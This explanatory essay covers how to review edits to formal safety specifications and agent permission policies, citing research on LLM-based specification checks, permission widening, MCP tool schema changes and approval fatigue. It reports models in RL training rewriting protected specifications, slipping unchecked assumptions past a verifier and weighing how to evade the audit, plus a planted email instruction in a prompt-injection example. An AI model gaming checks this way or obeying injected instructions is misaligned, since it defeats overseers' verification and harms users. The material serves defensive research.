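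When a comparison of two closed theorems is inconclusive, a person has to judge whether they make the same claim. Both theorems are true, so there can't be a witness to settle the case, as there can be for specifications with free inputs.

Nair and colleagues also constructed a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but its input condition excluded all the inputs the program had to handle. No program can violate such a specification on those inputs. Comparing only the output conditions would miss an edit that introduced this fault, so a reviewer should compare the input conditions separately.

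### Checking a statement without a trusted reference

The first version of a specification has no approved version to compare with. An approved version may also contain a mistake, and a proposed version that repeats it will pass any equivalence check. In both cases, someone has to compare the statement with what people wanted, which usually exists only in English.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to check whether a formal specification matches its original requirement. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described a list without its last element. The first model translated this correctly, and the second flagged the mismatch. When the first model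 could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The team tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal specification in four languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't do well merely by noticing that someone had edited the specification. For comparison, a single model saw both texts at once, along with the same list of harmless rewrites and common faults. These are the error rates for Lean and for Dafny, a language for verified programs:

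| | Faulty specifications missed | Correct specifications rejected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, single model | 4.1% | 30% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 11.6% | 13% |
| Dafny, single model | 7.7% | 14% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 5.5% | 8% |

Claimcheck made fewer errors overall than the single model in all four languages. But the single model may be preferable for a safety review in Lean, because it missed about a third as many faults as claimcheck did. Claimcheck's advantage may also disappear with better models, since a variant of it scored within one percentage point of the single model when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge. All the specifications were short, so the test shows little about long ones.

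Another option is to have a model formalize the requirement several times and see whether the results agree. A solver can check agreement properly if the specifications have free inputs and outputs. But models tend to repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked a model for 30 specifications of a program that finds the last place where a list of numbers decreases, or returns −1 if there is none. Eight contained the same error, allowing −1 for every list. Only five were correct, so a majority vote chose the wrong specification.

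Dai's team therefore required agreement between the two artificial languages mentioned earlier. They built both from pieces of the model's first attempts, but divided those attempts differently for each language so that the model couldn't reuse a formula's structure from one in the other. This reduced repeated mistakes modestly. On the easier of two sets of programming tasks, two wrong specifications agreed 22% of the time, down from 25% with a single language. On the harder set, they agreed 6% of the time, down from 10%.

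Between 44% and 69% of the specifications this method accepted passed all tests, depending on the model and the tasks, compared with 26% to 63% for majority voting. So at least three in ten accepted specifications were still wrong. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. Stronger models might do better, since the models tested were small and their first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

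Disagreement between specifications can also reveal an ambiguous requirement. One task was to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description didn't specify which of the two words may be empty or what should happen then. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "false" when the second word was empty, while in the other, all ten required "true". Both readings are plausible, so only the person who wrote the requirement can decide between them.

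## Checking every edit before it takes effect

A comparison protects people only if it finishes before the edited specification takes effect and someone has already decided how to respond to each possible result. The procedure below, for the specification of a guaranteed-safe AI system, combines the checks described so far with rules about who may approve which edit.

### A review procedure

1. Fix the approved version. Store the specification together with everything that affects its meaning: definitions, imported files, the world model, background assumptions, tool schemas, and the checker with its settings. Name the version by a *hash* of this collection, a short code that changes if any file in it changes.
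2. Choose the relation that counts as "same meaning", and any tolerance for small differences, before anyone proposes an edit.
3. Check that each version's assumptions can all hold at once.
4. Run the widening and narrowing checks against the version in force, and again against the last version that a person approved. These two can differ, because some edits take effect without a person's approval.
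5. Attach a witness for each difference and a certificate for each proof that there is none. The reviewer's own software checks both.
6. Decide using the table below. If the two comparisons in step 4 give different results, follow the lower of the two rows.
7. If the edit takes effect, give the new version its own name, run the verifier on the AI system again, and log which version was in force at each moment.

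| Widening check | Narrowing check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| proof that there is none | proof that there is none | the edit takes effect |
| proof that there is none | witness, or inconclusive | the edit takes effect if the AI system keeps an allowed response in every situation and nobody relies on what the edit may forbid; otherwise a person decides |
| witness | any | a person decides, with the witness in view |
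| inconclusive | any | refusal: the approved version stays in force |

Proposals for controlling AI agents already contain several of these steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of the field, recommends that systems show users the limits of a policy when asking for approval, and record the approved version so that later checks enforce the same one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each version name to always refer to exactly the same content, so any change of meaning needs a new name. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the active version at every step an agent takes, so that an investigator can replay a decision under the rules that applied at the time.

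### Quick narrowings and slow widenings

The decision table treats widenings and narrowings differently, as do several proposals. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a change that extends what agents may do, but lets either of two officers impose a restriction at once and report it afterwards. Its justification is that a default refusal "creates no new security risk". That is plausible for refunds and emails, but it fails for a specification that requires action, such as an emergency stop, so the decision table adds a condition for narrowings.

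Wu and colleagues define a policy change as non-expanding if, for every user intent, body of evidence, context and time, the new policy allows only actions that the old one allowed. They point out that a later version number or additional rules don't guarantee this. The definition assumes that the *root policy*, a set of limits that everyday policies can't override, stays the same. They leave open how to prove that a change is non-expanding. Their test program covers one kind of money transfer.

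*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, sorts edits by their form instead. Raising a spending limit or clearing the list of permitted addresses requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding one address requires only a confirmation. People can understand these rules without knowing any logic, but the rules name only eight kinds of edit, and other kinds can also widen what the agent is allowed to do.

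Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a solver-based version of the rule in *Progent*. A language model writes a list of permitted tool calls for the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The solver z3 then checks whether the new list allows only calls that the old one allowed. If it does, the update takes effect automatically; otherwise it needs approval.

In the paper's main example, the agent learns from an email that it has to post a message on the chat service Slack, which requires wider permissions. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the next update narrows the permission so that the agent can message only that user. A later email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the language model responds by proposing a permission to send email, z3 classifies the update as a widening, and the approver can refuse it.

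On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted instructions of this kind, only 6% of the updates were widenings. The share of successful attacks depended on the setting:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First list only, no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates take effect automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first list and every widening | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first list. Few attacks succeeded even when every widening took effect, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about the value of careful approval.

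*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies a similar rule to the tools themselves. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol, in which a server publishes each tool's name, description and schema. A user approves a tool once, but its developers keep releasing new versions. The rule compares each new schema with the approved one. If the new schema doesn't allow any argument to take a new value, the approval carries over. If it allows a new value, or if the comparison is inconclusive, the rule suspends the tool and refers the decision to the user.

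The team ran the rule on 604 releases of 39 public servers, which contained 1,197 schema changes to existing tools. In 580 of these changes, every old call stayed valid, so an ordinary compatibility check would have accepted them. But 412 of them allowed some new value, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. The team also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan them. It could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those asks for approval again after such a change.

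### Delay and approval by habit

The reviewer has to answer more questions when more kinds of edit count as changes. Over the 21 months of releases, Ameur and colleagues' rule would have led to 645 questions about existing tools. Asking about every schema change would have led to 1,197, and asking about every change of any kind to 2,004, of which 807 concerned only a description or title. Skipping those 807 is risky because a description can contain instructions that mislead the agent, and the rule doesn't compare descriptions.

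Computing time was a smaller cost. A decision took 22 milliseconds in the median case and 10.5 seconds in the worst one.

Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions may lead people to approve without reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports stronger evidence from a test in which people had to spot dangerous commands. They caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

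These figures are second-hand, and they concern single commands, not edits to a specification. Anthropic also used its comparison with manual review to justify replacing much of that review with an automatic classifier. Still, a procedure that relies on human approval should assume that reviewers will become less attentive. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's *plans*, so people may read more carefully when a request covers a whole piece of work. A team could therefore group related widenings into one request and put the witness at the top, in plain words. It could also occasionally insert a harmful edit to measure how many its reviewers catch.

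Refusing inconclusive edits also causes delays. How often a check is inconclusive depends on the language and the solver. In Ameur and colleagues' data from real servers, the check was inconclusive in only 20 cases. On an artificial benchmark with more complicated schemas, their rule triggered a question for 123 of 270 harmless changes, partly because it doesn't analyse schemas that link several arguments.

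If an edit is refused, its author can rewrite it more simply, split it into parts that the solver can handle, or supply a proof. A person could also overrule the refusal, but without a witness to examine, this is the hardest kind of approval to give responsibly. Letting inconclusive edits through would reward people for writing obscure ones.

The delay is most dangerous when the edit repairs a fault. A team can prepare for this by building emergency restrictions into the approved version, such as "stop all charging" or "lower the limit to 40 degrees", and checking them in advance. Anyone on duty can then switch one on without a new comparison. In the AAM/5C model, for example, immediate restrictions may use only the controls that the signed policy already provides. Undoing a faulty change in that model means republishing the earlier content under a new version number, because bringing back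 the old number would also restore permissions revoked since then.

Trial runs can add protection, but they also add delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) first runs a candidate policy in the background while the active policy makes the decisions, and the team examines the cases where the two disagree. The candidate then goes live for a limited share of traffic, and a person reviews every activation. Such trials are good at finding legitimate work that an edit would block. But they may miss an edit that makes the policy more permissive if the change matters only in situations that didn't arise during the trial.

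### Edits that leave the main text unchanged

Suppose the main file contains only the battery rule h → ¬c, "if the battery is hot, the charger is not on". Each of these edits weakens the guarantee without changing that file.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A definition or import | in a shared file, "hot" changes from above 45 degrees to above 60 | replace defined names with each version's own definitions before comparing |
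| A schema or a default on error | a dead sensor used to count as "hot" and now counts as "cool" | compare over the raw inputs, with "missing" and "error" as possible values |
| The mapping from tool calls to effects | the "pause" command used to cut the current and now only halves it | store a description of each tool's effects with the version, and compare the descriptions |
| The world model | the assumed cooling rate rises from 10% to 12.5% per minute | until a person approves the new model, admit only controllers that pass under both |
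| The background assumptions | one file puts the outside temperature below 40 degrees, and an edit to another puts it above 50 | look for a case that satisfies all the assumptions, and check that the dangerous cases are still possible |

Edits to schemas and defaults can cause changes in meaning that are easy to overlook. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands for agents, let the agent choose the *shell*, the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, but a user who had permitted certain commands with one shell in mind could no longer tell what those commands would do.

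Before Ameur and colleagues corrected it, their own rule had a gap of this kind and accepted 27 of 330 widenings in a benchmark. In 24 of these, the new schema had removed an argument that was required or had a default value. If the default was "sandbox on", for example, whether the sandbox is on then depends on the server.

For the mapping from tool calls to effects, Zhou and Zhang give a general condition. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. Write E(M(P)) for all the effects these controls let through, and α for a translation of those effects into the policy's vocabulary. The condition is

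α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that just says "may send mail". The mail service accepts the credential and delivers a message to Bob, which ⟦P⟧ doesn't contain.

Checking the condition requires knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which list the data a tool may read, the recipients it may send data to and the changes it may make elsewhere. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, its contract has to change even if its name and arguments stay the same. This change is hard to notice when the tool runs on someone else's computers. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing developers' descriptions, code changes and observed network traffic between versions, but present this as a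 direction for research. In a staged test by Ameur and colleagues, a tool that changed its behaviour but kept the same schema got past every rule, including one triggered by any change to the published definition.

In the world-model example, the outside air is at 25 degrees and the specification limits the battery to 45, so the battery may be at most 20 degrees warmer than the air. If it loses 10% of that excess per minute, charging may heat it by 2 degrees per minute. The edited model puts the loss at 12.5%, which allows 2.5 degrees per minute. If the real rate is still 10%, a controller that heats the battery at the new limit brings it to 50 degrees. Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to check observations against the world model while a system runs. This could expose the wrong cooling rate, but perhaps only once the battery is already too warm. Requiring controllers to pass under both models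 prevents the problem but delays any benefit from a model that really is better.

If the assumptions contradict each other, every controller passes verification, including one that always charges. One case that satisfies all the assumptions rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't rule out an assumption such as "the battery never gets hot", which is consistent but means the rule never applies. The team should keep a list of situations that the assumptions must allow, such as a hot battery with a working sensor. It can also keep a deliberately bad controller that the verifier has to reject after every edit.

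### Small edits that add up

If an exact check shows that each version allows nothing its predecessor forbade, then the last version allows nothing the first forbade, no matter how many edits there are. Ameur and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove this for their rule, assuming that each comparison is correct.

Tolerances don't have this property. Suppose the specification limits the risk of an accident to 1%, and the team lets edits through without approval if they raise the limit by no more than 0.1 percentage points. An editor, or an AI system that proposes edits, can then submit twenty of them:

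| After edit | Limit | Change from previous version | Change from last version a person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

The permitted risk has tripled, but comparing each version with the previous one never shows a change of more than 0.1 points. The check stops the series at the second edit if it compares each version with the last one a person approved.

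The comparison with the previous version is still necessary. Suppose a person approved a temperature limit of 45 degrees, and the system automatically lowered it to 40 after a fault. An edit that restores 45 doesn't exceed what the person approved, but it removes a restriction added because of the fault.

Approved changes can add up as well. If a reviewer approves an increase of 0.1 percentage points twenty times, each approval becomes the new starting point, and the limit again reaches 3%. The request should therefore also show the total change since the last full review, and the team should set a maximum for that total. The total should cover the whole specification, because twenty edits that each raise the permitted risk of a different kind of accident by 0.1 points can raise the chance of at least one accident by up to 2 points. Changes to the world model should count toward the same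 total, because a revised estimate can also allow a controller that was previously rejected.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for agents that update themselves. Before testing an update, developers must set the largest loss they will accept in each protected ability, so that they can't loosen the limit after a disappointing result. They must also test the update on fresh data. Small losses can still add up if developers compare each update only with the previous one.

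### Keeping the specification fixed during training

The check can be much simpler when nobody has a legitimate reason to edit the specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a given specification. The models earned a reward when a program verifier accepted their work, so without a further check they could also earn it by weakening what the program had to guarantee, excluding difficult inputs, or telling the verifier to assume what they were supposed to prove.

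An audit therefore examines every submission. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. New line breaks, comments and a different order of independent clauses don't matter, but any clause that is weaker, stronger, missing or new counts as a failure. A second part of the audit searches for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. The result of the audit overrides that of the verifier:

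| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| accepted by the verifier, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions on one set of tasks failed the audit, depending on model size, because the models rewrote specifications they had been told to leave alone. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. On a second set of tasks, based on real Python projects, it ended at 0.4% when the model had to write both the program and the proof.

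These rates count only what the audit detects. The comparison of specifications is strict, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the search for forbidden commands can catch only those on its list. In one episode, a model completed an impossible proof by using an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted it. After the audit penalised this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

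The audit would also reject a harmless rewrite, such as replacing h → ¬c with ¬(h ∧ c). This isn't a problem here, because the models don't need to rewrite the specification. A team whose engineers edit the specification needs to compare meanings instead, for example with the two one-sided checks in AWS's tool for Cedar or, for theorem statements, an audit like SemantEq's.

### Tested parts and proposals

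| Part of the procedure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Naming versions by their exact content | Wu and colleagues' requirement, with a test program for one kind of money transfer |
| Automatic narrowings, approval for widenings | Shi and colleagues tested it on agent tasks, and Ameur and colleagues on past releases of tools |
| No automatic acceptance of inconclusive edits | Ameur and colleagues built it into their rule and counted the questions |
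| Rejecting any altered specification | Ma and colleagues tested it in training |
| Careful human approval over months | no test in these studies |
| Descriptions of tools' effects | Zhou and Zhang's proposal |
| Requiring controllers to pass under the old and new world models | proposal |
| Comparing with the last version a person approved, with a maximum for the total | proposal |

The tests also had limits. Ameur and colleagues used a scripted agent in their staged attacks, and no users answered their 645 questions. Shi and colleagues compared permissions for single tasks, which may be simpler than a specification that has to last for years. None of these teams tried the whole procedure on a system with a world model and a safety proof.

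### Objections and replies

Engineers make most edits because they want to change the meaning, so a test for equivalence may seem to answer a question that nobody asked. But the two one-sided checks also show *how* the meaning changes, and a reviewer can compare that with the stated purpose. The engineer can even declare the intended difference as a formula D. The solver then looks for widenings outside it:

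Q ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬D

Suppose an engineer wants to permit charging a hot battery in an emergency, written e, and declares D = e. If the proposed version is (h ∧ ¬e) → ¬c, the query has no solution, so the edit permits more charging only in emergencies, as declared. If the proposed version is (h ∧ ¬e ∧ a) → ¬c, the solver finds a hot battery charging with no emergency and a broken alarm. A person still has to decide whether charging in an emergency is acceptable, but doesn't have to search for side effects. Many edits don't need a person at all, and in Ameur and colleagues' data, 553 schema changes passed without a question.

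A more serious objection is that the procedure also preserves mistakes in the approved version, and equivalence with a wrong specification is worthless. The procedure can still stop later edits from undoing, without anyone noticing, the work people put into getting the specification right. It should also make mistakes easy to report. In the episode with the unchecked assumption, no program could satisfy the specification, but the model had no way to report this, so the best it could honestly do was submit a partial proof. A model that finds such a fault should be able to propose an edit, which then goes through the same review as any other.

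Finally, somebody can edit the checker or its settings. Adding assumptions, loosening a tolerance or turning on a switch that ignores findings would let widenings through without any change to the specification. The first step therefore stores the checker and its settings with the approved version, and any change to them should need a person's approval, whatever the comparison shows. Refusing inconclusive edits also helps, because a checker given too little time then blocks edits instead of accepting them.

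Checking every edit before it takes effect gives no protection against a checker that wrongly reports "no widening". In a benchmark, the software library on which Ameur and colleagues built their rule made this error on 37 of 314 widened schemas, and with their corrections it made none. After every change to the checker, a team should therefore repeat its tests on edits with known effects, and keep those edits where the people and AI systems that propose new ones can't alter them. Wu and colleagues similarly treat the root policy separately, since a change to it falls outside their definition of a non-expanding edit and requires a fresh decision on every action. No further program checks changes at that level, so the list of things that only people may alter has to be short enough for them to read in full.
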